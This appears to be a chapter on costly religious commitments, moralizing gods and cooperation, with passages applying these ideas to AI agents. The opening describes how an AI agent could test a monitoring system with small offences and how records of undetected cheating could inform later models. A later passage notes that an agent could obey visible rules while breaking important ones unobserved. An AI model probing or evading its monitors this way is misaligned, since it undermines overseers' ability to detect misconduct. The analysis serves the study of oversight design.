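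Believers would find it very hard to discover that no god is watching them. Many divine punishments come after death, and the rest look like ordinary bad luck, so a believer who cheats and prospers can't conclude that nobody saw her. An AI agent can learn more about a monitoring system, because the system either acts within a known time or doesn't, and the agent can test it with a small offence before risking a large one. Many copies of the same model may also face the same system. If one copy cheats without consequence and a record of this reaches the next model's training data, that model starts out with information about a gap in the monitoring.

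A company can record everything its AI agents do, which no ancient ruler could do with his subjects, and use other software to review the records. This raises the chance of detecting misconduct without requiring the agents to believe anything false. It also brings back the work that belief in a watching god was supposed to save, since someone has to build the monitor, act on its reports and make sure the agents have not evaded it.

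## Costly commitments as proof of loyalty

A believer who fears a watching god may be a good partner, but nobody can see her fear, and anyone can claim to feel it, including a cheat who wants believers to trust her. Many religions therefore ask for more than a profession of faith. Their members fast, give up pork or alcohol, wear clothes that strangers find odd, or walk over hot coals. These are costly commitments, sacrifices that a group asks of its members and that a free rider would not find worth making.

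Much of this sacrifice seems to benefit nobody. Fasting, unlike tithing, doesn't pay for things the group needs. In *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992), the economist Laurence Iannaccone offered an explanation that assumes no special religious motives. He treated a religion as a club whose members enjoy what they produce together, so each gains when the others take part more fully. He argued that such a club can benefit perfectly rational members by imposing useless burdens on them.

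### How a useless burden can pay

An entrance fee is the simplest burden, but it can't screen out free riders on its own. In the ten-player token game, a person who stays out of the group keeps her twenty tokens. If she joins nine people who give everything, she ends with 60 tokens if she does the same and 74 if she gives nothing. Membership is therefore worth 40 tokens to a contributor and 54 to a free rider, so any fee high enough to keep out the free rider will keep out the contributor too.

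The burdens Iannaccone describes instead make activities outside the group harder. A strict diet makes it awkward to eat with outsiders, and strange clothes may put off employers. The group can enforce such rules even if it can't tell who is contributing, because it can see what people wear and eat.

Suppose the rules of a strict group destroy 80% of the value of every token a member keeps. The table shows what two people would end up with if the other nine members gave everything. The first person values each token she keeps at 1. The second has a well-paid job and a busy social life, so she values each token of her time at 4.

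| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Stays outside | 20 | 80 |
| Joins a lenient group and gives everything | 60 | 60 |
| Joins a lenient group and gives nothing | 74 | 134 |
| Joins a strict group and gives everything | 60 | 60 |
| Joins a strict group and gives nothing | 58 | 70 |

Both people would join the lenient group and give nothing. With the strict group, the first person does best by joining and giving everything, and the second does best by staying away. The strict rules keep out the second person, who would have been a free rider, which economists call screening. They also turn the first person from a free rider into a contributor by making her alternatives less attractive, which economists call a price effect.

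The first person loses nothing to the rules here because she keeps no tokens, but real members have to keep something to live on. If all ten keep five tokens, each ends with 46 in the strict group, compared with 50 if they could have behaved the same way in a lenient one. The rules waste four tokens per person, but 46 is still far better than the 20 each would have if everyone were a free rider.

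Moderate strictness can be worse than none, because it can burden members without getting them to cooperate. If the rules destroyed only half the value of a kept token, the first person would end with 64 and the second with 94 by giving nothing, so both would join and free-ride.

### Signals to partners and displays to learners

Costly signalling theory holds that sacrifice works because of what other people infer from it, whereas in the club model it works even if nobody infers anything. The anthropologist William Irons proposed that religious acts are "hard-to-fake" signs of commitment to a group. Sosis (2003) turned this idea into a simple graphical model in *Why aren't we all hutterites?*, partly to work out how demanding a ritual must be to keep free riders away.

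The entrance fee can work on this account if contributors expect to stay longer than free riders. Suppose the group catches and expels a free rider after one round, while a contributor stays for five. Membership is now worth 200 to the contributor and still only 54 to the free rider. A fee of 100, or an initiation so painful that people would pay 100 to avoid it, leaves the contributor 100 ahead and the free rider 46 behind. Anyone who accepts it therefore gives the others a reason to trust her. Any fee or equivalent ordeal between 54 and 200 has the same effect, because a lower one would let free riders in and a higher one would keep contributors out too.

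Sosis's model also suggests why groups may require private rituals, which no potential partner can observe. Praying in private may strengthen a person's belief and so make the public sacrifices feel less burdensome.

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who studies cultural evolution, proposed in 2009 that costly acts also influence people who are learning what to believe. A child hears many claims and has to judge which ones adults really believe. If a man says that a well is safe and then drinks from it, he gives her evidence that he believes it, although drinking does him no harm if he is right. Henrich calls such acts credibility-enhancing displays. *The Evolution of Prosocial Religions* (Slingerland, Henrich and Norenzayan, 2013) explains that learners who pay attention to these displays are harder to manipulate with beliefs that the speaker doesn't hold.

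A signal of loyalty has to require a sacrifice too great for a cheat to make, while a credibility-enhancing display only has to be something an unbeliever would be unlikely to do. Slingerland and colleagues note that a sincere believer needn't feel the sacrifice as a loss. The display affects cooperation indirectly. When adults fast, their children conclude that the god is real and follow his rules because they expect him to punish disobedience.

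In Henrich's models, costly displays can sustain beliefs that would otherwise die out. This could help explain how fear of a god survives when cheats who lack that fear earn more. But such displays could also sustain belief in a god who demanded raids on the neighbours. And in some of the costliest rites, such as human sacrifice, the victim suffers for someone else's display.

### Which communes lasted

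Communes offer a natural test because sharing work or property attracts free riders, and historians can often find out when a commune broke up. Stephan and Stephan studied 143 American communes that operated between 1776 and 1900. Of the religious ones, 63% lasted ten years, compared with 17% of the secular ones. A later comparison by Sosis, published in 2000, also found that religious communes lasted longer.

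In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), Sosis and Bressler tested whether sacrifice explained the difference, using records of the restrictions and rituals that 83 nineteenth-century American communes imposed on their members. Religious communes with more of these requirements lasted longer than those with fewer. Among secular communes, having more requirements did not predict lasting longer.

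The club model has trouble explaining the result for secular communes, since nothing in the table above depends on a god. A ban on meat or alcohol ought to screen free riders out of a socialist commune as well. The sociologists Stark and Bainbridge had suggested that religious communes are sturdier because their members expect their main reward after death, while members of secular communes expect a better life now and can see whether they are getting it. The same may apply to sacrifices. A socialist who has given up meat and sees no benefit may start to question the rule, while a believer can suppose that God has a reason for it.

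Slingerland and colleagues describe the result as cultural group selection in action. As the less demanding religious communes broke up, the average number of costly rituals among those remaining rose, even if no commune changed its rules. The between-group term in Price's equation measures this kind of change. But survival is only part of fitness, because a commune that lasts for decades without growing or founding others leaves few copies of its rules. The Shakers forbade sex, so they had to recruit every new member from outside.

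Devotion may lead people both to accept harsh rules and to stay together, in which case the rules themselves do little. Causation could also run the other way, because a commune that survives longer has more time to add rules. It may also leave better records of them. Sosis and Bressler compared religious communes with one another, which reduces the risk of mistaking an effect of religion in general for an effect of its rules, but this comparison can't separate the effect of the rules from that of members' devotion.

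Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, raised a different objection, that earlier researchers had mostly compared religious and secular communes without allowing for other differences. They followed 454 American communes from a 1995 directory and found that 85 had disbanded by 2000. The survival rate was 86% for religious communes and 78% for the rest. When they allowed for size, age, land ownership and other characteristics, neither religion nor a joining fee significantly predicted survival. Nor did income sharing or a rural location, both of which demand more of members. Larger and older communes and those that owned their land were more likely to survive.

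This weakens the case for a simple effect of religion, but it is a poor test of costly rules. Missing data limited the full analysis to 233 communes. Its best estimates were that a joining fee doubled the odds of survival and a religious path raised them by about half, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out chance. Religious communes were also about three and a half years older on average, so if religion had helped them reach that age, adjusting for age would hide some of its effect.

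The directory also left out many of the strictest groups, including traditional monasteries and Hutterite colonies, whose members hold property in common. Bader and colleagues had no measure of how strict a commune's theology was, and they did not test whether religious communes with more rituals outlasted those with fewer.

### Paying to play with better partners

In *Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs*, Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues (2013) tested whether sacrifice still works without a shared faith. Students played a public goods game in groups of four. Each had ten tokens, and every token put in the common fund paid 0.4 to each member. In the ordinary version, a kept token was worth 1. In the sacrifice version, each player first chose a value for kept tokens, from 0.95 down to 0.55. The researchers grouped players who had made similar choices and set the value of a kept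 token in each group to the average its members had chosen. The rest of each kept token's value was lost.

Even at the lowest setting, a kept token was worth more than the 0.4 a player got back from giving it away. Players who cared only about money, and expected everyone else to care only about money, should therefore have chosen 0.95 and given nothing. Unlike the strict group's rules in the table above, the sacrifice could not make giving profitable, but it could still help if generous people used it to find one another.

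The sacrifices largely separated free riders from other players. The researchers asked players how much they would give for each average amount the others might give, and classified them as free riders if they would give essentially nothing in every case. Among the 120 participants, about 16% of the free riders chose a sacrifice, compared with roughly half of everyone else. In the first sacrifice round, free riders made up 9% of the sacrifice groups and 41% of the other groups.

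In the same round, members of the groups with the greatest sacrifice gave an average of 7.0 of their ten tokens, while members of the groups with the least gave 1.9. If a kept token is worth 0.6 in the high-sacrifice groups, these averages imply that their members earned more despite the sacrifice, about 13.0 each compared with 10.7 in the low-sacrifice groups.

To test whether sacrifice changed how people behaved as well as whom they played with, the researchers assigned another 40 students to groups at random. In the first round, students in high-sacrifice groups gave 4.1 tokens and those in low-sacrifice groups gave 4.5, so the sacrifice alone had not made them more generous. In a later sacrifice round, the high-sacrifice groups gave 4.4 tokens and the low-sacrifice groups 1.8, so a price effect may have contributed by then.

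The experiment answers the objection about reverse causation better than the communes can, but on a very small scale. Only twelve people were in the first round's high-sacrifice groups, and nobody had to keep up a sacrifice for years. Some free riders also joined these groups. For most levels of sacrifice, a free rider who joined would have earned at most about 1 more on average than in a low-sacrifice group, and would have earned more only about half the time. The screening worked because many free riders declined a gamble with a small average gain.

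### Prayer, firewalking and reputation

Richard Sosis and the economist Bradley Ruffle looked for a similar pattern among real believers in Israeli kibbutzim, collective settlements that are either religious or secular. They used a game in which players take money from a shared pool and do better as a group if each takes less. Members of religious kibbutzim cooperated more than members of secular ones, and Slingerland and colleagues report that participation in ritual accounted for the difference. People who attended synagogue more often were more cooperative, especially with members of their own kibbutz.

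Regular worship might make people cooperative, or it might reveal that they already were. Signalling theory is compatible with the second possibility, since it requires only that attendance be informative about how cooperative people are. The game can't rule out a more damaging possibility, which is that people who like to do what is expected of them both attend synagogue and cooperate when a researcher is watching.

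A signal also works only if other people notice it. In *Discerning devotion* (2016), the anthropologist Eleanor Power tested this during 20 months of fieldwork in two villages in Tamil Nadu, South India, where Hindus and Christians live side by side. She asked residents which of their neighbours were generous, hardworking, devout or of good character. People who invested more in religious life had better reputations for many of these qualities, including some that concern how they treat others.

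Reputation also went along with practical help. *Social support networks and religiosity in rural South India* (Power, 2017) maps whom villagers turned to for loans, errands, advice and other support. People who worshipped regularly and performed costlier public acts were more likely to provide every kind of support and to have someone who helped them in return. In *Collective ritual and social support networks in rural South India*, Power (2018) found that people who worshipped together were more likely to support each other, but did not cut themselves off from villagers of other denominations.

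Regular worship often did more for a person's standing than the painful acts at the annual Hindu festival, where some villagers walk on fire or have hooks put through their skin and swing from a crane. This could fit signalling theory if years of attendance demand more in total than one day of pain, or if an insincere person could endure the day but not the years. But *Religiosity and gender bias structure social networks*, a study of another village, reports nearly the opposite. Distant pilgrimages improved a person's reputation there for every prosocial trait, while daily practice mainly made the person seem devout.

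The theory also assumes that committed people find a sacrifice less costly, or more rewarding, than others do. *Estimated costs and benefits of participation in an extreme ritual in Mauritius* compares how Tamils and Christians of African descent judge the Kavadi, a demanding Tamil ritual. The Tamils expected lower physical costs and larger benefits than the Christians did, as the theory suggests, but they also expected higher financial costs. When asked whether people would trust them more for taking part, Tamils most often answered "a little bit likely", while Christians most often answered "unlikely".

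Even an honest signal can leave people with the wrong reputation. In Power's villages, prominent people seemed to gain more from the same public acts. *When does reputation lie?* (Dumas, Barker and Power, 2021) presents a model in which observers judge a person partly by the support she already has. In a talk on "reputational poverty traps", Power explains that the model's signals are informative on average, but that well-connected people of low quality can keep a good reputation, while good people who start with little support may be unable to earn one. She suspects that caste and gender produce such traps.

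Loyalty to a group does not imply goodwill towards outsiders. Slingerland and colleagues cite a study of 60 small-scale societies, which found that men endured the most demanding rites, including scarification, where warfare was frequent. In surveys and experiments in the West Bank and Gaza, people who attended religious services more often were more likely to support martyrdom missions. Costly commitments can thus hold a group together for defence, trade or attack, and they are better evidence of a disposition to help one's own group than of a disposition to help people in general.

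### What can an AI agent give up?

A language model will fast, pray or swear loyalty if a prompt tells it to, and doing so takes little computing time. A disloyal agent can produce the same words just as easily, so the words don't distinguish loyal agents from disloyal ones.

Other features of software make more serious sacrifices unreliable. An operator can copy an agent that has passed a test, whereas a person who has undergone a painful initiation can't pass the experience on to impostors. The operator can also reset the agent's memory or bring it back under a new name after a group expels it. The cost usually falls on the owner. Wasting a million dollars of computing time shows that she was willing to spend the money, but she may not know how her agent will behave.

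Copying also removes some of the risk that kept free riders out of the sacrifice groups. Each student who infiltrated such a group had one chance, and about half of them lost. A company with thousands of agents can accept many losses if the average gain is positive, so a sacrifice that deters a cautious person may not deter the company.

A posted bond is one way to impose a real cost. The owner deposits money with a third party and loses it if her agent is caught cheating. Suppose an agent can gain 30 by cheating and has a 50% chance of detection. A bond of 100 makes the expected loss 50, which is more than the gain. An honest owner loses only the use of the money until it is returned, whereas a believer who fasts for a day never gets that day back.

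But if a hundred copies share that bond, they can all cheat at once, gaining 3,000 in total and losing 100. Each copy therefore needs its own bond, which also makes copying expensive. Someone must hold the money and judge whether the agent cheated. A missed delivery is easier to judge than subtly bad advice. Binding contracts, which researchers have tested on language models, also depend on terms that somebody can check.

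A reputation can serve as a bond that an agent builds up by behaving well. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, argue that others can trust a reputation only if it rests on costly acts, such as cooperating when a partner might take advantage. In an experiment they describe, learning agents chose partners by reputation and came to cooperate. However, the reputation recorded only an agent's latest move, so a cheat could have behaved well once to attract a partner and then exploited that partner.

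Dasgupta and Musolesi describe another experiment in which a central reputation system did not produce cooperation by itself. In their own simulations, letting agents punish their partners raised cooperation, and it worked better when agents could also choose partners and see reputations. For this to carry over to commercial agents, a bad reputation has to stay with the agent that earned it. If new identities are free, an agent with a ruined reputation can start again. A good reputation can also outlast the conduct that earned it, because a company can replace the underlying model overnight.

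An agent may give up nothing by opening its code to inspection, but the code could still be better evidence of loyalty than a sacrifice. Believers judge one another by their fasting because they can't read one another's minds. If an agent's program is simple enough, a partner could read it and verify that the agent will cooperate. An agent built on a large neural network is much harder to check, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like a list of rules. The partner also has to be sure that the agent is running the code that was inspected.

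Being transparently cooperative can also make someone easier to exploit, as it did in Ao and Wu's model until people could refuse partners. Inspection therefore helps cooperators most when they can use it to choose their partners.

The closest equivalent to a religious sacrifice may be a constraint that an agent visibly keeps when it would gain by breaking it. Suppose a purchasing agent refuses a bribe worth 5 in each of twenty deals, giving up 100 in total. A cheat waiting to steal 30 would have no reason to do this, but one waiting to steal 500 would still profit. A record of restraint is therefore good evidence of loyalty only when the stakes are not much larger than what the agent has already given up. It is even weaker evidence if the agent could tell that the bribes were a test.

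An agent's record of refusing bribes could also work as a credibility-enhancing display for other agents. On Henrich's account, a human observer takes the refusals as a sign that the agent means what it professes. But an agent that learns by payoff-biased imitation would copy those that took the bribes and earned more. Displays could spread a value through a population of AI agents only if the agents learned in a way that gave weight to sacrifice. Otherwise, their designers would have to select for restraint directly.

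### Rules with no purpose

Pointless rules may help a group even if following them proves nothing about anyone's loyalty. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2019), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call them "silly rules", as opposed to important rules such as bans on harmful conduct. If serious offences are rare, members seldom find out whether their group still punishes such offences, whereas enforcing a dress code gives them evidence every day. In a simulation, groups with silly rules that imposed little burden retained more of their members after a shock to confidence in enforcement.

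Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) tested a related idea in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, using agents that learned by trial and error. They published a later version in 2022 as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. In the standard setting, eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of twelve, moved around a grid and ate berries of 24 colours. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one colour was poisonous. A hundred steps after eating a poisonous berry, an agent began to get only 1 point from each further berry. The delay made it very hard to work out which berry had caused the drop.

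The researchers gave some populations a taboo on eating the poisonous berry. An agent that broke the taboo appeared to the others in a different colour. Any agent that then hit it with a "punishing beam" gained a net 15 points, and the offender lost 35. An agent that hit an innocent one lost 20 points. Other populations had a second taboo, on a harmless berry, with the same penalty.

Populations with no taboo never learned to avoid the poison, and those with two taboos avoided it better than those with one. Köster and colleagues explain that agents had to learn how to punish before others could learn what to avoid, and the second, silly taboo gave them more practice at punishing. It also made punishment more accurate. Some populations with one taboo relapsed into hitting innocent agents, while those with two did not.

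Enforcing the second taboo used up points, because every justified punishment lowered the group's total by 20, even when the offence had harmed nobody. The group earned more with two taboos only in the middle stages of training. This advantage tended to be larger when the poison was harder to identify, though it did not rise steadily with the difficulty.

This is evidence that pointless rules work as training, not that they prove commitment. The agents avoided the harmless berry because others would hit them for eating it, so a selfish agent had as much reason to comply as any other. The researchers also wrote the taboos and rewarded agents for enforcing them, which removed the problem of getting agents to punish others when doing so leaves them worse off. Finally, the two taboos looked alike to agents that had not learned which berry was poisonous. An agent that could tell them apart could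 follow the silly rule in public and break the important one when nobody was looking.

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) models shared rules without punishment. Its agents learn a group's rules by watching experienced members, and the rules persist as members come and go. Agents that start with no rules can also converge on shared ones. But the researchers built in a willingness to comply and studied only how agents learn the rules. They suggest that agents without that willingness might comply if they learned to expect punishment.

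## Did moralizing gods come before large societies?

Experiments can show that a demanding ritual or fear of a god makes people cooperate somewhat more, but not that either one helped societies grow from bands of foragers into empires. The Big Gods hypothesis is a claim about that history, so scholars have tried to test it by finding out whether moralizing gods or large societies came first.

Norenzayan and colleagues say that large societies grew and moralizing gods spread over roughly the same 12,000 years. They report that such gods appear in fewer than 10% of the smallest societies that anthropologists have described but are widespread in the largest. They argue that farming made large settlements possible and increased competition between groups, and that this competition favoured groups whose gods, rituals and rules kept members working together.

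Norenzayan and colleagues treat religion as one of several routes to cooperation, along with property rights, inherited leadership and markets. They do not claim that people need religion to be moral or that large societies cannot exist without it, and they expect large societies to promote moral gods as well as the reverse. In 2013 Slingerland and colleagues, a group that included Norenzayan, wrote that religious packages "facilitated the origins of complex, large-scale societies". By 2016 Norenzayan and colleagues allowed that in some places the society may have grown first and the gods may have helped it survive.

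That flexibility makes the hypothesis hard to refute, so it helps to separate three claims. If moralizing gods caused societies to grow large, they should usually appear first, and growth should speed up afterwards. If they only helped sustain large societies, they could appear late, but societies with them should have held together better than those without. If they merely accompanied growth, something else caused both, and the link should disappear once researchers control for it. Evidence that growth usually came first would count heavily against the first claim but hardly at all against the second.

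### A threshold of a million people

*Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (Whitehouse, François and colleagues, 2019) covered 414 societies in 30 regions over 10,000 years. The data came from Seshat, a databank in which researchers record, century by century, what historians and archaeologists know about past societies. The team combined 51 measures, such as population, levels of government and the use of money and writing, into one score for social complexity. China around 1900 scored 1, and a society in Illinois around 400 BC scored 0. A score of 0.6 corresponded to about a million people.

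A religion counted as moralizing if its followers believed that a god who created or governed the cosmos enforced human morality, or that any supernatural being or force, including karma, punished unfairness, disloyalty to the group or failure to return favours. The earliest case was Egypt around 2800 BC, where people believed in supernatural enforcement of *maat*, or right order. Mesopotamia followed around 2200 BC, Anatolia around 1500 BC and China around 1000 BC. In ten regions, the team found no evidence of such beliefs before colonial rule.

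In the twelve regions with complexity scores from both before and after moralizing gods appeared, complexity rose more than five times faster before the gods than after them. In ten of these regions, the gods appeared within a century of the score passing 0.6. Whitehouse and colleagues concluded that societies did not need moralizing gods to grow large, though such gods may have helped hold multiethnic empires together.

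The team proposed that ritual had mattered more in the early stages. On average, standardized religion, with daily or weekly rites or a hierarchy of officials to police them, appeared about 1,100 years before moralizing gods. But when the team tested whether complexity grew faster after such rituals appeared, the results were inconclusive.

University press releases claimed more than the paper did. The University of Oxford's *Moralizing gods appear after, not before, the rise of social complexity* said that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing was a consequence of complex societies and not a cause, and Keio University's *Big data reveals coevolution of religion and society over 10,000 years* (2019) made the same claim in its subtitle. Even if the paper's dates were right, they could not show that large societies produced belief in these gods.

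### Unknown or absent?

The dates depended on how the analysis treated missing data. Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues reported in *Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (2021) that 490 of the databank's 801 entries on moralizing gods, or 61%, were "unknown". A line of code in the analysis had changed them all to "absent", and the original paper did not mention this in its description of its methods. Most of the unknown entries came from societies of under a million people.

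In the twelve regions, Beheim and colleagues found only one entry that recorded moralizing gods as known to be absent before their first appearance. That entry was for China's Middle Yellow River Valley, and historians dispute it. Slingerland and colleagues had already argued in 2013 that scholars wrongly cite early China as a civilization without moral gods.

A hypothetical example shows how much this coding can matter. A region's people have no writing, and nobody knows when they began to believe in a god who punishes cheats. By AD 700 an empire has annexed the region, and the empire's scribes describe the belief. Seshat codes a region's size as that of the state occupying it, so the region's complexity score jumps at the same time as the belief enters the written record.

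| Year | Complexity score | Entry for moralizing gods |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.18 | unknown |
| 400 | 0.20 | unknown |
| 500 | 0.22 | unknown |
| 600 | 0.24 | unknown |
| 700 | 0.60 | present |
| 800 | 0.64 | present |
| 900 | 0.68 | present |
| 1000 | 0.72 | present |

A researcher who treats "unknown" as "absent" will date belief in the god to 700. The score rose by 0.40 in the three centuries before that date and by 0.12 in the three centuries after it, so growth seems to have come first. But if the belief was just one century older than the record, the order seems to reverse, because the score rose by only 0.06 in the three centuries before 600 and by 0.44 in the three centuries after. The results differ because the score jumped between 600 and 700, which is before the first date but after the second. A researcher who keeps the unknown entries as unknown can say only that people held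 the belief by 700.

The real data were just as sensitive. When Beheim and colleagues moved the first appearance of moralizing gods back by one century in all twelve regions, complexity grew almost twice as fast after the gods appeared as before. They also point to Hawaii, where the databank's first evidence of moralizing gods dates from the arrival of Europeans who could write it down. Studies of other Pacific peoples suggest that Hawaiians had held such beliefs for much longer.

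The 2019 analysis may have dated moralizing gods later still because of how it defined them. It left out Seshat's data on whether gods cared about murder, theft and several other matters. Beheim and colleagues say the earliest such concern they could identify in Mesopotamia was with murder, in the law code of Ur-Nammu from about 2100 BC.

Whitehouse and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They pointed out that people in nine of the twelve regions were writing before the first evidence of moralizing gods, by an average of 400 years. This is a reasonable argument, since scribes there had time to mention such gods. But the scribes also had to choose to write about a god's morals, and their texts had to survive. Writing could also disappear, as it did in the Kachi Plain in what is now Pakistan. It first appears there in 2500 BC and is then missing from the record until 300 BC,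 when the first evidence of moralizing gods also appears. The delay is 2,200 years if counted from the first writing, but zero if counted from its return.

*Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*, a reply from the original team, argued that the critics had mishandled places where conquest or contact brought moralizing gods from societies that were already complex. Historians may know roughly when the new god arrived in those places, so moving the date back makes little sense. Beheim and colleagues got compatible results from the six regions where moralizing gods had not been brought in this way. They also noted that a missionary's arrival does not show whether the local gods were already moral.

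Beheim and colleagues then dropped the unknown entries, fitted a statistical model to the rest, and estimated that moralizing gods emerged about 958 years before their first appearance in the databank, in societies of far fewer than a million people. The scarcity of recorded absences seriously weakens this estimate. When unknown entries were counted as absences, the correlation between missing and absent values was 0.97, which implies that only about a dozen of the 311 known entries recorded an absence. A model fitted to those entries is likely to find moralizing gods nearly everywhere. The critique shows that the databank could not support the 2019 conclusion, but it doesn't establish that moralizing gods came first.

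The critics were not neutral either. They included Norenzayan, Henrich and Slingerland, who had developed the Big Gods hypothesis, and six of them worked on another historical database. This doesn't undermine their point about the code, which anyone could check because Whitehouse and colleagues had published it.

### The retraction and the second attempt

Whitehouse and colleagues retracted their paper in July 2021. In the notice, which Retraction Watch reprinted, they accepted that they should have marked the relevant centuries as "absent" or "inferred absent" in the databank instead of converting the unknown entries during the analysis. This matters because a historian who infers that a belief was absent has to give reasons, which other historians can challenge, whereas the code converted every gap automatically.

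The team maintained that its revised data still strongly supported the original conclusion. Beheim told Retraction Watch that he had objected less to that conclusion than to the lack of openness about how much data was missing. A London School of Economics press release, *A fresh look at the origins of moralising religions*, said that the critique had reopened the debate and that moralizing gods and large civilizations might have evolved together.

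For their reanalysis, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues (2022) expanded the databank and used a more direct test of cause and effect. They again found that the largest increases in complexity came before moralizing gods, and that the gods did not contribute to those increases.

In a companion paper, *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2021) describe how they now handle gaps. They start from a century with good evidence that a belief was absent and infer that it was also absent in earlier centuries, back to the last conquest, migration or other upheaval. They justify this by arguing that culture usually changes slowly and that moralizing religion seldom declines once it has taken hold. As a check, they repeated the analysis without these inferences, leaving out the unknown entries,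 and their main results held. This procedure is much better than the original, though neither version can recover a belief that left no trace.

### War, farming and a missing effect

Turchin and colleagues also began to measure moralizing religion by degree instead of recording it as present or absent. They scored each religion on seven features: whether its gods or forces are mainly concerned with how people treat one another; whether punishment is certain; whether it covers many kinds of conduct; whether it falls on the guilty person rather than the community; whether it applies to rulers; whether elites believe in it; and whether commoners do. A religion with all seven scored 1, and each missing feature halved the score, so a religion with none scored 1/128.

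In the 19 regions that grew past about 200,000 people, complexity rose fastest around the time they passed that size. The largest increases in moralizing religion came about 300 years later on average. This fits the order the 2019 paper reported, although the delay varied widely between regions.

The team then tried to predict each region's score from conditions there a century earlier. It allowed for the region's previous score and the influence of nearby societies and those with related languages. The table gives the estimated effects in standard deviations to make them comparable.

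| Condition a century earlier | Effect on moralizing religion | Effect on complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Military technology | 0.052 | 0.065 |
| Cavalry | 0.095 | 0.073 |
| Farm productivity | 0.095, weakening at high levels | 0.049 |
| Herding | 0.031 | none found |
| Complexity | none found | – |
| Moralizing religion | – | −0.038 |

If moralizing gods had helped societies to grow, as the Big Gods hypothesis holds, the last figure should be positive. It is slightly negative and could easily be due to chance, and its margin of error nearly rules out a benefit as large as that of cavalry. Turchin and colleagues conclude that war and farming drove both complexity and moralizing religion, and that neither complexity nor moralizing religion caused the other.

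In their account, nomads on the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas learned around 1000 BC to fight on horseback with short, powerful bows and iron-tipped arrows. Farming states within their reach had to raise much larger armies to survive. The states that survived were those with many soldiers and taxpayers, and with institutions, including religious ones, that held people together.

Turchin and colleagues reject the claim that moralizing gods made societies large, but still believe that competition between groups favoured religions because they helped people cooperate. If they are right, they would still need to explain why moralizing religion had no measurable effect on complexity.

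One possible reason is that the analysis follows regions, not states. Suppose an empire with a moralizing god conquers an equally large empire without one. The conquered region's score for religion rises, but its complexity score hardly moves, because one large state has replaced another. Belief in the god may have helped the empire win, but the analysis would not detect that. It should be better at detecting whether moralizing gods kept states from shrinking or falling apart, because it counts a fall in complexity as much as a rise. So the missing effect is some evidence against the claim that these gods sustained large societies, as well as the claim that they caused them.

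The measures of war are indirect, since they record weapons, armour, fortifications and horses rather than how often people fought. Turchin and colleagues grant that the real cause might be another process that tends to accompany these things. (Horses also carried merchants and missionaries.) They add that there is little direct evidence that preparing for war leads people to believe in moral punishment.

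The team did answer one of Beheim's complaints, at least in part. On average, the first trace of any of the seven features appeared about 1,000 years before moral conduct became the main concern of a region's religion (the median gap was 450 years). When the team used this earlier date, moralizing religion still had no detectable effect on complexity. According to Turchin, Whitehouse and Larson's own later account in *Big gods and big science*, most scholars who commented on their work broadly accepted its conclusions, while some wanted to see other measures before rejecting the hypothesis.

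### Islands without writing

Scholars can also study the order of events without written records. Joseph Watts and colleagues did this in 2015 for the Austronesian peoples, who settled islands from Madagascar to Hawaii. They borrowed a method from evolutionary biology, working back along a family tree of cultures to estimate whether a belief arose before or after chiefs and states. For example, if many related peoples believe in spirits who punish theft, their shared ancestors probably did too.

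As Whitehouse and colleagues summarize the result, belief in supernatural punishment came before complex political systems, but belief in a supreme moral god did not. This is some of the best evidence that watchful, punishing spirits helped societies grow. It also makes "Big Gods" a poor name, because the beings that came first were not big gods. Atkinson (2016), writing with Watts, welcomed the idea that lesser spirits can have the same effects as big gods, but noted that most of the supporting evidence concerned the God of Judaism, Christianity and Islam.

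Turchin and colleagues warn that this method's results can change a great deal with the assumptions behind the family tree. Whitehouse and colleagues add that the study sorted societies crudely into high and low complexity, and that Austronesia may be an exception. Studies of other regions have reached conflicting conclusions. Raffield, Price and Collard concluded that moralizing gods came before complex society in Viking-age Scandinavia, while Baumard and colleagues found that they came after it in the empires of Eurasia.

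Some scholars question the more basic assumption that the gods of small societies took little interest in morality. Much of the evidence for that assumption comes from databases of anthropologists' reports. Turchin and colleagues point out that these databases describe people at the time of contact with Europeans or under colonial rule, and often rely on outdated summaries. Purzycki (2025) argues in *Morality and the Gods* that religion and morality are commonly linked around the world, though in very different ways, and that the field's cultural history has shaped much of what scholars think they know about this link. For example, a missionary who expected a supreme lawgiver might not have noticed a river spirit that punished people for hoarding fish.

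If that happened often, part of the apparent rise of moralizing gods reflects an increase in good records, and the Big Gods hypothesis has less to explain. But moral concern may still have become more central as societies grew. The scores that Turchin and colleagues gave religions stay low in small societies and climb steeply once populations exceed about 200,000, which could mean that morality went from a minor concern of the gods to their main one.

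### When the state keeps watch

A society that can catch and punish cheats by other means has less need of a god to do it. Poulsen and DeDeo found signs of such a substitution in *Cognitive Attractors and the Cultural Evolution of Religion*. They used the Database of Religious History, in which scholars answer standard questions about religious groups, and took the yes-or-no answers to 20 questions for 407 groups. Twenty such questions allow more than a million combinations of answers, of which these groups displayed only 260. The researchers therefore built a model to estimate how likely every combination is:

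P(σ₁, …, σ₂₀) = exp(Σ Jᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ + Σ hᵢσᵢ) / Z

Each σ is +1 for a yes and −1 for a no. The number hᵢ reflects how common a yes is for question i, and Jᵢⱼ is positive when the answers to questions i and j tend to match. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table shows what the model implies about whether a religion has a god who watches people and whether it has one who punishes them.

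| The religion's god | All religions | Religions with state support |
|---|---|---|
| Watches and punishes | 0.427 | 0.404 |
| Watches but does not punish | 0.089 | 0.052 |
| Punishes but does not watch | 0.083 | 0.122 |
| Neither watches nor punishes | 0.400 | 0.433 |

Watching and punishing usually go together, perhaps because people imagine gods as rather like human beings, and a person who cared enough to punish would also keep watch. But a god who does both is barely more likely than one who does neither. The model provides no evidence that religions drift towards big gods simply because such gods are easier to believe in.

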